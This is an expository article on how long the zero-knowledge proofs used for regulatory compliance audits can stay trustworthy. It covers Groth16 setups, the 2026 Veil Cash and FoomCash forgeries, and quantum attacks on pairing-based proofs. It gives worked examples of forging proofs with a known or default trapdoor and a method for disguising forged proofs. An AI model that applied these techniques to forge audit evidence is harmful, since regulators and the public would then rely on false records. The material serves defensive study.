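# How long the cryptography behind compliance proofs can last, and how to replace it without losing the record

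## What a compliance proof promises and what it rests on

A compliance proof is a short cryptographic file that shows a computation obeyed a stated rule, without revealing the computation. The idea comes from interactive and zero-knowledge proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s but made efficient enough for general use only in the 2010s. Blockchains are the best-known users of such proofs, for private payments and for checking large batches of transactions with little computation. Auditing is a newer application. In every practical design, trust in the proof depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for anyone to solve. The main evidence for such an assumption is that capable people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

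Suppose a regulator requires the operator of a large computer system to file a daily proof that the day's computations followed a rule, and the regulator must still be able to rely on any of these proofs 300 years later. Over that time, one operator files about 110,000 proofs. If someone then has reason to question a proof from the first year, the operator may be long gone, and mathematicians will have had three centuries to attack the problem on which the proof rested.

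The regulator is invented, but its filings are plausible. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a financial institution proves to an auditor that its credit-risk scores came from an approved AI model, run on approved data, without revealing the model.

### From a rule to a file

Before anyone can prove compliance with a rule, the rule has to be restated as an exact claim about numbers. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) does this for SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on the models that banks use. Its fair-lending claim is that, on a sample of records, a model's approval rates for white and nonwhite mortgage applicants differ by no more than a threshold. Uddin and colleagues tested the method on 32,768 real applications from 2022 with a simple four-variable model, using 32 proofs that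 each took under four seconds to make. Other parts of the guidance are hard to state as claims about numbers. For example, someone independent must validate each model. A proof can show that a separate key signed the validation, but Uddin and colleagues concede that it cannot show that the signer reviewed the model seriously.

Software then turns the claim into a circuit, a set of equations that use only addition and multiplication on whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime p. Scaramuzza and colleagues write this as C(x, w) = y, where x is the public input, y the public output and w the witness, meaning the private data that makes the claim true. Even a comparison takes some ingenuity in this language. To show that a gap g is at most a threshold t, the prover (the party making the proof) supplies twenty extra numbers, and the circuit requires:

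t − g = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2¹⁹b₁₉, with bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every i.

The small equations force each bᵢ to be 0 or 1, so the sum lies between 0 and about a million. If g is slightly larger than t, then t − g wraps round to a number just below p, which is too big for twenty binary digits, so no choice of the bᵢ works.

Next the prover runs the computation and records every intermediate value. These values are part of the witness, which can be much bigger than the thing being audited. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that allocates a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory to prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) for a language model with 7 billion parameters. A regulator who wants to prove the same statement again later, under a newer scheme, has to ask who will keep the witness. The prover also publishes a commitment,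 a short fingerprint that fixes the private data without revealing it, and computes the proof from the witness.

Checking the result requires only the public values, the proof and a small file called the verifying key, and takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing the proof takes much longer. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes, and that proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of methods for governing AI systems in use, lists such proofs for frontier models as still needing research. That judgement may soon be out of date, since Xia and colleagues also list a system called Attestable that proves 53 tokens (word fragments) a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor.

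A proof covers only the equations in its circuit, which usually contains a rounded version of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the rounding error at up to one part in a thousand, which could matter near a legal threshold. An operator could also file valid proofs about the approved model while running a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave that problem to other tools, such as hardware that attests which program is running.

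### Soundness, zero knowledge and arguments

A proof system is sound if nobody can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) gives a strict form of this definition, in which the verifier accepts a false claim with at most some tiny probability, whatever the prover does. Designers aim for a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, a program that knows only the public statement. If the simulator can produce something indistinguishable from a real proof, the real proof cannot reveal the private data.

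The strict form of soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Most compliance proofs would be SNARKs, which do not meet it. A SNARK, or "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", is a short, quickly checked file showing that the prover knows data that satisfies a given set of equations. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. Accepted proofs of false statements may well exist, and security depends on nobody being able to find one in a feasible time. This hardly matters for a login that lasts a few seconds, but it matters a great deal for an archive, because the search can become easier after the regulator has filed the proof.

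Designers accept this weakness because it makes short proofs possible. Thaler reports strong evidence that no proof system with strict soundness can handle general circuits using very short messages. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a cryptography lecture course, describes a related limit. On standard beliefs about computational complexity, no proof system for general statements offers both strict soundness and zero knowledge that holds against unlimited computing power, so at least one of the two must depend on an assumption.

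The soundness of a SNARK always rests on a computational assumption. *Quantum Disruption* (Mallick, Zeldin and colleagues, 2025) points out that zero knowledge, however, is often unconditional in the common pairing-based SNARKs, so it would survive even an attacker whose quantum computer could forge proofs at will. The private data behind an old proof may therefore stay safe long after the proof has lost its value as evidence.

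### The problems assumed hard

SNARKs fall into three main families.

- **Pairing-based proofs** assume that nobody can work out by what secret number someone has multiplied a point on an elliptic curve, along with some related problems about pairings.
- **Hash-based proofs** assume that nobody can find two different inputs to a hash function that give the same output.
- **Lattice-based proofs** assume that nobody can find a solution in small whole numbers to a large system of linear equations that wrap round at a fixed number, or recover a secret from such equations once someone has added small errors.

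IPTF, an Ethereum project on privacy for institutions, lists pairing-based proofs at a few hundred bytes and hash-based proofs at roughly 50 to 250 kilobytes. It describes lattice-based systems as still at the research stage.

Cryptographers state the strength of a scheme in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. At 128 bits, a common target, a machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years. At 80 bits, it would need two weeks. Over centuries, faster machines alone could make even a 128-bit attack practical. If a forger can perform 2⁸⁰ steps today and that number doubles every two years, 128 bits lasts 96 years, though physical limits may well stop the doubling sooner. The more serious risk is that someone finds a better attack. A new algorithm can remove many or nearly all of the bits the day it is published,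 and nobody has a good way to forecast that.

Hash functions appear in all of this, including in systems that are not hash-based. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, commonly 256 bits, that looks random and changes completely if anyone alters the file. A 256-bit hash gives 128 bits of security against collisions, because a random search tends to find two inputs with the same hash after about 2¹²⁸ tries. To commit to a list of records, an archivist hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, called the Merkle root. If the regulator put all 110,000 daily proofs into one Merkle tree, anyone with the root could check that a given proof is in the list using 17 more hash values, about half a kilobyte.

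### How a conversation becomes a stored file

Cryptographers design most of these systems as conversations. The prover commits to some data, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers. This may repeat for many rounds. The commitment must come before the challenge, because a prover who knew the challenge in advance could shape the commitment to fit it. A transcript is no use to the regulator's successors, because they cannot tell whether the challenges were random or whether the two sides agreed on them beforehand.

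In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published the standard way round this. The prover computes each challenge as the hash of the statement and of every message so far. Nobody can predict that hash before fixing the messages, so the challenge still comes too late to help a cheat, and the whole exchange becomes one file that anyone can check at any date. (Some pairing-based systems get the same effect from their setup.)

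The file is weaker than the conversation in one respect, because a forger can retry without a verifier noticing the failed attempts. Working alone, the forger can change the first message and hash again until the hash produces a challenge they can answer. A one-in-a-trillion chance of cheating successfully is low enough for a conversation, but forging a file at those odds takes about a trillion hashes, which one graphics card can easily compute. Designers therefore have to make the chance of cheating far smaller for a file.

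The usual security argument also has a gap, because it treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. In 2022 Thaler wrote that nobody had broken a real-world protocol through this gap, and the known counterexamples were protocols designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) then described an attack on GKR, a standard and popular protocol, that produces accepted proofs of false statements after the Fiat-Shamir step. The attack needs a circuit that the attacker helped design, so it does not invalidate every proof of this type, but it is a reason for the regulator to control the circuits instead of accepting whatever the operator submits.

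### Four things that can fail

If someone solves the hard problem, the mathematical assumption fails. Every proof that depends on it, including the honest ones, then loses its value as evidence unless something else shows that the proof existed before the break.

The setup can fail even if the mathematics is sound. Some systems, including the most compact pairing-based ones, need public parameters that a group of people generate from secret numbers, which they must then destroy. IPTF states that at least one participant must be honest and the secrets must be destroyed. Anyone who obtains the secret numbers, known as the trapdoor, can forge proofs from the first day.

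A compliance proof also rests on the circuit and the code around it being correct. If the comparison above left out the one equation that forces b₀ to be 0 or 1, the prover could set b₀ to whatever makes the sum come out right, and any gap would pass, however large. Thaler mentions real implementations of Fiat-Shamir whose programmers forgot to include the statement in the hash, which led to attacks. 0xparti's textbook chapter *Choosing a SNARK* warns that software with errors like these goes on accepting proofs and prints no error message. Mistakes in the data can have a similar effect. Uddin and colleagues found that their software had read a placeholder code in the mortgage records as a real value, which distorted the fairness figure. They noticed because it also made a proof fail. A milder distortion could have produced a valid proof of the wrong number.

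Finally, the record-keeping can fail. A valid proof is useless if nobody can find the verifying key or say which rule the circuit expressed. Scaramuzza and colleagues link each proof to a hash of the compiled circuit, the model's weights and the tables it uses, and any recompilation breaks that link. An archive built this way has to keep the original circuit, weights and tables, and software that can read them, for as long as the proofs matter.

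If the witness was stored, the operator or its successor can often repair the damage from a broken assumption, a leaked trapdoor or a faulty circuit by re-proving, which means making a new proof of the old statement. Re-proving cannot make up for lost records, and a stronger assumption does not fix a circuit that is missing an equation.

### Harvest now, forge later

Security planners worry about "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which an attacker copies encrypted data today and waits for a computer that can read it. The corresponding threat to evidence is less familiar. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) calls it "harvest now, forge later" and applies the idea to the signed audit logs of regulated AI systems, which organisations may have to keep for 10 to 30 years. According to the online reference page *What Is Trust Now, Forge Later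 (TNFL)?*, an older name, "trust now, forge later", grew out of a 2018 description of the same risk to digital signatures.

Suppose an operator overseen by the 300-year regulator breaks the rule one day in year 3 and files nothing for that day. In year 40, somebody solves the mathematical problem that the proof system's security depends on. The operator's successor then makes a proof for the missing day, dates it to year 3 and adds it to the archive, where it passes every check. The forger needed to collect very little beforehand, because the verifying key and the form of the statement were already public. The break is just as awkward for an honest operator, which can no longer show that its own proof from year 3 is genuine. Independent evidence of when each file came into existence would settle both cases, but somebody has to create that evidence before the break.

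If a proof system's zero knowledge is unconditional, a future quantum computer cannot extract private data from its proofs, because the proofs do not contain that information. 0xparti's warning that an attacker could record today's proofs and extract the data later is therefore too broad. The older threat of recording encrypted data now and decrypting it later still applies to the witnesses themselves, if the operator keeps them in encrypted storage so that the statements can be re-proved.

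These risks are easier to accept when a proof only has to last a short time. Scaramuzza and colleagues choose a pairing-based system for their financial audit, knowing that a large quantum computer would break it, because they expect the proof to matter for only 5 to 10 years and such a machine to take longer to arrive. The regulator with a 300-year archive has no comparable forecast for pairings or for either of the other families.

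## Trusted setup ceremonies and the forgeries at Veil Cash and FoomCash

Pairing-based proofs are short because their designers accept a trusted setup, whose secret numbers somebody must destroy. Groth16, named after the cryptographer Jens Groth and the year 2016, is among the most widely used of these systems. Its proofs take up 128 bytes, however long the computation. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, ranks the systems that need a new setup for every circuit as the most efficient in proof size, proving time and checking time. In February 2026, strangers used proofs of false statements to withdraw money from two blockchain projects, which revealed that both projects had left their Groth16 setups unfinished.

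### The Groth16 equation

Multiplying a fixed base point G on an elliptic curve by a number a gives a point aG that hides a. Hidden numbers are easy to add, since aG + bG = (a + b)G. A verifier needs a pairing to multiply two of them. A pairing is a map e that takes one point from each of two groups and satisfies e(aG, bH) = e(G, H)^(ab), where H is the base point of the second group. The result lies in a third group, so a verifier can multiply hidden numbers only once, which is enough to check an equation between products.

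A Groth16 proof consists of three points, A, B and C. The verifier accepts it if

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(L, γ) · e(C, δ).

The points α, β, γ and δ come from the setup and belong to the verifying key. The verifier computes L from the public inputs. Let a, b, c and ℓ be the numbers hidden in A, B, C and L, and let the Greek letters also stand for the numbers hidden in their points. The equation then becomes

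ab = αβ + ℓγ + cδ (modulo a large prime p).

An honest proof satisfies it because the prover's values satisfy the circuit. Software combines the circuit with those values into three polynomials, U, V and W. The values satisfy the whole circuit exactly when UV − W = ht for some polynomial h, where t is a fixed polynomial that depends only on the circuit. The setup chooses a secret number τ and publishes points that let a prover evaluate these polynomials at τ without learning τ. Testing at one secret number is enough in practice, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d of the about 2²⁵⁴ possible numbers.

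Leaving aside some random numbers that hide the witness, the honest prover uses a = α + U(τ) and b = β + V(τ). Multiplying these gives

ab = αβ + [βU(τ) + αV(τ) + W(τ)] + h(τ)t(τ).

Each pairing on the right of the verifier's equation accounts for part of this sum:

- **e(α, β)** is a constant. It forces A and B to contain α and β, and the mixed terms in the bracket then force the prover to build U, V and W from the same values.
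- **e(L, γ)** covers the part of the bracket that comes from the public inputs, and so ties the proof to one particular statement.
- **e(C, δ)** covers the rest of the bracket, which comes from the witness, together with h(τ)t(τ).

The setup publishes the points used to build L already divided by γ, and those used to build C already divided by δ, so a prover can't move terms from one to the other. If the prover's values don't satisfy the circuit, dividing UV − W by t leaves a remainder. The prover would have to include that remainder, divided by δ, in C, but the published points don't allow this.

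### Forging a proof with the trapdoor

Someone who kept the secret numbers has no such difficulty. They pick any a and b they like and solve for the third number:

c = (ab − αβ − ℓγ) / δ.

This formula contains no witness. *Break*, a public teaching notebook by duyuefeng0708, demonstrates the forgery using arithmetic modulo 101 instead of the real 77-digit prime. One of the false claims in the notebook is "I know an x with x² = 50". No such x exists, because no square leaves a remainder of 50 when divided by 101.

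Suppose the secret numbers are α = 7, β = 11, γ = 3 and δ = 5, and let the public value 50 stand in for ℓ. The forger picks a = 10 and b = 20. Then c = (200 − 77 − 150)/5 = −27/5. Dividing by 5 modulo 101 means multiplying by 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. This gives c = 35. The verifier compares ab = 200 with 77 + 150 + 35 × 5 = 402. Both leave remainder 99 when divided by 101, so the proof passes.

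The forger needs to know only the ratio of γ to δ to forge a proof of any statement. Copying A = α and B = β from the verifying key cancels the first two products and leaves ℓγ + cδ = 0, so the forger sets c = −ℓ(γ/δ). In the example, c = −50 × 3/5 = 71, which also passes the check.

In an honest proof, the random numbers left out above make A and B uniformly random, and the equation then allows exactly one C. A forger who picks a and b at random produces files with exactly the same distribution, so no test on the file can distinguish a forgery from an honest proof, even with unlimited computing power.

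Groth16's proof of zero knowledge depends on the trapdoor that makes forgery possible, so its designers could not have removed the trapdoor by being more careful. The simulator in that proof receives the trapdoor, picks a and b at random and solves for c, exactly as a forger does. Wang and colleagues report a related theorem of Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro that no system can have ordinary zero knowledge and also stay sound when a cheat has generated the parameters. Transparent proof systems, whose parameters involve no secret, avoid the problem by letting their simulator choose the outputs of an idealised hash function, which nobody can do with a real one.

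A leaked trapdoor does not expose the operators' private data. *Conclusion of the Powers of Tau Ceremony* (Bowe and Davies, 2018) states that the proofs stay zero-knowledge even if every participant in the setup was compromised. But Wang and colleagues add that deliberately malformed parameters can leak a bit of the witness, so a prover should check the parameters' form first. Groth16 allows this check without any extra data.

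### Ceremonies and the one honest participant

If one person ran the setup, everyone else would have to trust that person for as long as the proofs mattered. Organisers therefore split the work among many people in a public ceremony. The parameters are the points τG, τ²G, τ³G and so on. Each participant in turn picks a random number s, multiplies the first point by s, the second by s², the third by s³ and so on, and then erases s. The parameters now encode sτ in place of τ.

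The final secret, τ, is the product of everyone's numbers. Suppose three participants choose 6, 10 and 4, again modulo 101. The product is 240, which leaves a remainder of 38, so τ is 38. If only the second participant erases their number, the other two can work out only that τ is 24 times an unknown number, and it could still be any of the 100 nonzero values. One honest participant is therefore enough to keep τ secret. Nobody can later force that participant to reveal the number, because it no longer exists.

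Participants also have to prove that they knew their own number, that they kept the pattern of powers intact, and that their number was not zero, because a zero would wipe out the earlier contributions. Anyone can check these proofs afterwards in the transcript, the public record of the ceremony.

A Groth16 ceremony has two phases. The first produces powers of τ that any circuit up to a certain size can use. The second adapts them to one circuit, with each participant multiplying δ by a random number. Each phase needs at least one honest participant.

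Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, held the first well-known ceremony in 2016. It had only six participants because the protocol of the time could not handle more, according to *Completion of the Sapling MPC* by Electric Coin Company, which developed Zcash. The company then helped design the two-phase protocol, which lets participants join and leave during a ceremony.

| Ceremony | Date | Contributions | Result |
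|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash Sprout | 2016 | 6 | Parameters for one circuit, in an older proof system |
| Powers of Tau | November 2017 to April 2018 | 87 | Reusable first phase for Groth16 |
| Zcash Sapling | May to August 2018 | 91 | Second phase for Zcash's new circuits |
| Ethereum KZG | January to August 2023 | 141,416 | Powers of τ for any use up to a fixed size |

The last figure counts contributions, so it overstates how many independent people took part. The Ethereum Foundation (2024), which supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, warns that many contributions came from linked addresses under one owner's control. These repeat contributions did not harm the result.

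Wang and colleagues distinguish setups by how far their output can be reused. A circuit-specific setup, as in Groth16, serves only one circuit. A regulator that used Groth16 would have to hold a new second phase every time it changed a rule or recompiled a circuit. A universal setup serves every circuit up to a fixed size, but the proofs are longer. The survey lists three curve points for a Groth16 proof, and seven curve points plus seven other numbers for Plonk, a popular universal system. An updatable setup lets anyone add a contribution later, and the trapdoor stays hidden for any parameters that include at least one honest contribution.

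### What a known τ does to a KZG commitment

Many universal systems, including Plonk, use KZG commitments, named after their inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Ethereum held its ceremony so that it could use them in EIP-4844, an upgrade that lets other systems post large batches of data cheaply. A KZG commitment is a single point, f(τ)G, that fixes a whole polynomial f and any list of data that f encodes.

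Later the owner may want to show that f takes the value y at some point z. If it does, then f(X) − y is divisible by X − z, and the quotient q is a polynomial. The owner computes π = q(τ)G from the public powers of τ, and the verifier uses a pairing to check that

f(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − z).

If f(z) is not y, the division leaves a remainder, so q is not a polynomial and the public powers can't be used to compute π. Someone who knows τ can instead divide by the number τ − z, so π = (f(τ)G − yG)/(τ − z) passes the check for every y.

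With τ = 38 from the three-person ceremony above and f(X) = X² + 3, the commitment hides f(38), which is 33 modulo 101. The true value at z = 2 is 7, and the honest quotient X + 2 equals 40 at τ. To claim the value 50 instead, the forger computes (33 − 50)/(38 − 2) = −17/36, which is 36 modulo 101. The verifier multiplies this by 38 − 2, which is also 36, and gets 84 modulo 101, the same as 33 − 50.

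The forger does not need to know f, because the commitment is public. Wang and colleagues point out that a known τ therefore breaks the soundness of every proof system built on these commitments. Sharing one large ceremony saves a lot of work and brings more scrutiny than a small project could attract. But if τ ever leaks, every archive that relied on that ceremony loses its evidence at once.

### Two setups that nobody finished

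zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces the first known thefts by forged SNARK, at Veil Cash and FoomCash, to a skipped setup step rather than a leaked trapdoor. Both projects used snarkjs, a common toolkit for Groth16. When snarkjs starts the second phase of the setup, it writes the same public base point into the verifying key for both γ and δ as a placeholder. The first contribution then multiplies δ by a random number and leaves γ unchanged. The developers of both projects skipped that contribution and deployed the key with the placeholder still in it.

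With γ = δ, the ratio that a forger needs is 1, and everybody knows it. The last two pairings merge:

e(L, γ) · e(C, δ) = e(L + C, γ).

Setting C = −L makes this equal to 1, and setting A = α and B = β satisfies the rest of the equation. The forger reads all of these points from the public key or computes them from the public inputs. The same method works for any statement.

Veil Cash is a privacy pool on Base, a network linked to Ethereum. Users deposit 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and later withdraw it by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. According to DefiLlama, a site that tracks such projects, somebody withdrew 2.9 ether, about $5,700, on 20 or 21 February 2026 without having deposited anything. They used 29 forged proofs in one transaction. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that the security firm Decurity moved another 2.025 ether out of the remaining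 pools to safety, and that whoever took the 2.9 ether later returned it, for unknown reasons. An outside firm had audited Veil Cash, but the audit did not cover the contract with the faulty key.

FoomCash, a lottery on both Base and Ethereum, had the same fault and held much more money. On 26 February, two parties working separately used the forgery to take more than 99.9 percent of its tokens on each network. QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) describes an attacker who stole about $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base. zkSecurity disputes reports of an attack and says that well-meaning hackers were rescuing the funds. This section follows zkSecurity's account, though duha, who took the Base funds, is a member of zkSecurity's team.

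What happened to the money mostly supports zkSecurity's account. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. Decurity, which had emptied the Ethereum contract, returned $1.84 million the same day and received a $100,000 fee. Duha kept $320,000 from Base, where FoomCash had publicly promised the funds to anyone whose code could take them. The team reportedly asked for most of it back before giving way. "Rescue" is a good description of what Decurity did on Ethereum, but Duha was closer to claiming a prize. The three accounts give totals from about $1.4 million to $2.26 million, probably partly because the token was hard to value.

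Anyone could have found the fault by comparing two entries in a public key. Yet FoomCash's prize, worth about $500,000 and on offer since June 2025, went unclaimed for eight months, until after an analysis of a smaller theft was published. Public parameters are a safeguard only if someone has the job of checking them. After the thefts, zkSecurity asked another firm, Dedaub, to scan many Ethereum-type networks for the same fault. Dedaub found no other faulty Groth16 contract with significant money or recent activity.

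That scan would miss a key made by a single developer who runs the missing step alone and keeps the random number k. Then δ = kγ, so the two entries differ and the key looks normal, but the developer can forge any proof with C = −L/k. Checking that γ and δ differ shows that somebody contributed, but not whether that person discarded k.

Both projects also held balances, and people noticed the forgeries because money moved. A compliance archive has no balance, so nothing goes missing if an operator files a forged proof that last Tuesday's computation followed the rule. The forged proofs at Veil Cash and FoomCash were recognisable afterwards because A and B were copies of α and β, but a forger could easily have disguised them by picking random numbers r and s and replacing A with rA, B with B/r + sδ and C with C + srA. This keeps the equation true and makes A and B random.

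### Checking a ceremony after a hundred years

A properly run ceremony would have prevented both thefts. Whether such a ceremony can support an archive for centuries depends on what later generations can check.

A ceremony's main defence is its number of participants. NCC Group, a security firm that audited parts of the Sapling ceremony, notes that each extra contributor raises the chance that at least one is honest. If, very pessimistically, each participant independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping or leaking their secret number, there is a 53 percent chance that all six fail, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 87 do. With tens of thousands of independent participants, the risk is too small to matter.

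Participants may not fail independently, because a flaw in a shared random number generator could expose everyone who used it. If there is a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, and every participant runs the same software, the risk stays at 1 percent or more however many people join. To reduce this risk, Ethereum's organisers let participants choose among several separately written programs. They also set aside two weeks for 14 special contributions, which drew randomness from sources such as a satellite and a chemical explosion. Some participants used computers with no network connection and destroyed them afterwards. These few contributions may well add more security than the 100,000 or so that came after the first several thousand.

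Records are the other defence. The transcript of Ethereum's ceremony is a 242-megabyte file with a published hash, and anyone who has it can confirm that every contribution was well formed and that the final parameters follow from them. But Wang and colleagues list 37 ceremonies, the oldest only from 2016, and mark 15 as not having all their transcripts publicly available. A regulator can solve this part of the problem at little cost, since a national archive can store a few hundred megabytes indefinitely.

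Even a perfect transcript cannot show that anyone erased anything. Wang and colleagues explain that digital data can always be copied, so in general no one can prove that they deleted it, although some theoretical schemes that use quantum computation are an exception. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who took part in the 2016 ceremony, wrote in a draft quoted by CoinDesk (2016) that he and the others could not possibly prove to outsiders that they had not colluded. He also stressed that participants could be compromised against their will, for example through tampered software or hardware. He later took down his account of the ceremony until he had answers to some questions about the software.

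The organisers of that ceremony offered testimony instead. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes photographs, recordings and an invited journalist. The public did not learn until Fortune (2022) that one of the six participants was Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor. Such testimony is reasonable evidence while the witnesses are alive and people can question them, but a court in 2126 would have only old web pages about people it did not know.

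A regulator's official who contributes a number to a ceremony and destroys it knows that the setup is sound, without trusting any other participant. This is the strongest assurance a ceremony offers, but the official's successors don't inherit it. Updatable setups help a little, because each generation of officials can add its own contribution and rely on it for new proofs. Old proofs remain tied to the old parameters, so for those proofs successors must still trust people they never met, unless someone re-proves each old statement under the new parameters.

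For about ten years, a large and varied ceremony with a preserved transcript seems to be good protection, and the chance that every participant failed is probably smaller than the chance of a mistake in the circuit. Over a century, the objection that nobody can prove the secret was destroyed is stronger, mainly because an accused operator could not refute a claim that somebody kept it. Even proof of destruction would not rule out forgery, because the public parameters still contain τG, and anyone who can recover τ from that point, for instance with a large quantum computer, has the trapdoor.

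## What a quantum computer does to pairing-based proofs

Recovering τ from the public points G and τG is a case of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the number k given two points P and Q = kP on an elliptic curve. Computing Q from k takes a few hundred point additions. To find k from Q on a well-chosen curve with n points, the best known method for an ordinary computer needs about √n steps, or about 2¹²⁷ for a 254-bit curve. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would solve the problem quickly on a large quantum computer, but nobody has yet built a machine that can run it on curves of this size.

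### How Shor's algorithm finds a logarithm

Shor's algorithm looks for a repeating pattern that contains k. For any whole numbers u and v, the point uP + vQ equals (u + kv)P, because Q = kP. Lowering u by k and raising v by 1 therefore leaves the point unchanged.

An ordinary computer would have to try an enormous number of pairs (u, v) before it found two with the same point. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of all the pairs, which means that its memory gives every pair a weight at the same time. Reading the memory returns only one pair, at random, so the algorithm has to move the weight onto useful answers first. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, sets out four steps:

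1. Put u and v into an equal superposition of all pairs.
2. Compute uP + vQ for all of them in one pass.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to u and v, which turns a repeating pattern into its frequencies.
4. Read the result.

Suppose the curve has only 101 points and k is 38, the value of τ in the three-person ceremony described earlier. After step 2, the pairs that lead to the same point all satisfy u + 38v = c (modulo 101) for some constant c. In step 3, the contributions of these pairs to a reading (x, y) cancel out unless y = 38x (modulo 101). If the machine returns x = 5 and y = 89, then k = 89/5 = 38 (modulo 101). Only a reading with x = 0 fails to reveal k. On a real curve, a single run gives the answer more than half the time, and anyone can check it by multiplying P by k.

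### One computation for each setup

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing team, calls this use of Shor's algorithm an "on-setup attack". The attacker runs the quantum computer once, on public parameters, and recovers the secret that the ceremony's participants destroyed, which for KZG commitments is τ. Every later forgery needs only an ordinary computer, so the attacker could also sell the secret to people who have no quantum computer.

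Groth16 has several secret numbers, but the forgery described earlier needs only the ratio of γ to δ, which a single discrete logarithm reveals. In keys made with snarkjs, γG is the base point G, and the public proving key contains δG. The attacker can compute δ from these two points, then forge a proof of any statement with C = −L/δ. Each forgery then takes well under a second.

That attack breaks one circuit, but computing τ from a shared first phase breaks every Groth16 circuit built on it. Each circuit's proving key contains the point (t(τ)/δ)G. Someone who knows τ can calculate t(τ), divide it out and obtain (1/δ)G, which an honest setup never publishes. A prover whose values don't satisfy the circuit can then use that point to put the forbidden remainder, UV − W, into C.

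The 141,416 contributions to Ethereum's setup ceremony hide τ from Shor's algorithm no better than a single honest contribution would. Avoiding a ceremony does not help either if the system still relies on elliptic curves. Bulletproofs, a proof system used by the cryptocurrency Monero, has no trapdoor, but it is secure only if nobody knows the logarithms relating its fixed public points. Babbush and colleagues list it among the systems vulnerable to on-setup attacks.

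An attacker targeting an archive also has plenty of time. A thief who wants to intercept a Bitcoin payment has about ten minutes to find the key and would need a fast quantum computer. A regulator's parameters may stay public for decades, so a machine that takes a month is fast enough. The regulator would not see the attack, which is a private computation on a public file, and might never learn when its setup failed. It would therefore have to choose an early cutoff for trusting undated proofs.

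### How large a machine the attack needs

Quantum hardware makes frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. They measure the length of a computation in Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1 and use the most resources of any step in most designs. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve behind Bitcoin's signatures, takes 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. Either version would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits and run in about 20 minutes. In 2023, Daniel Litinski estimated that photonic hardware would need about 9 million physical qubits.

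Google's team withheld its circuits for fear of helping attackers, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof of their size. The last layer of that proof is Groth16, so a quantum computer could forge it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits produced a valid proof of false gate and qubit counts without a quantum computer, by exploiting flaws in the program that did the counting. Google's estimate has held up, because in June Schrottenloher published open circuits with about 1.5 percent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

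Other groups have since reached much lower qubit counts by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) is from Oratomic, which works with neutral atoms. *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for IonQ's trapped ions. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses Alice & Bob's superconducting "cat" qubits, which are built to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

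| Estimate for a 256-bit curve | Hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Superconducting cat qubits | 29,588 | 62 minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | Neutral atoms | 26,000 | A few days |
| Häner and colleagues | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days, with a 63% chance of success |

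The lower figures depend on hardware that is harder to build. The cat-qubit design assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, while *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives the longest measured time as 22 seconds. Google's estimate assumes hardware closer to existing processors, with error rates of about one in a thousand and connections only between neighbouring qubits.

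Someone attacking an archive has plenty of time, so they can also split the work into several runs. The newest of these estimates, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), divides the attack on secp256k1 into 102 runs, each needing 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The total work is several times larger, but the machine has to stay free of errors for much less time at a stretch.

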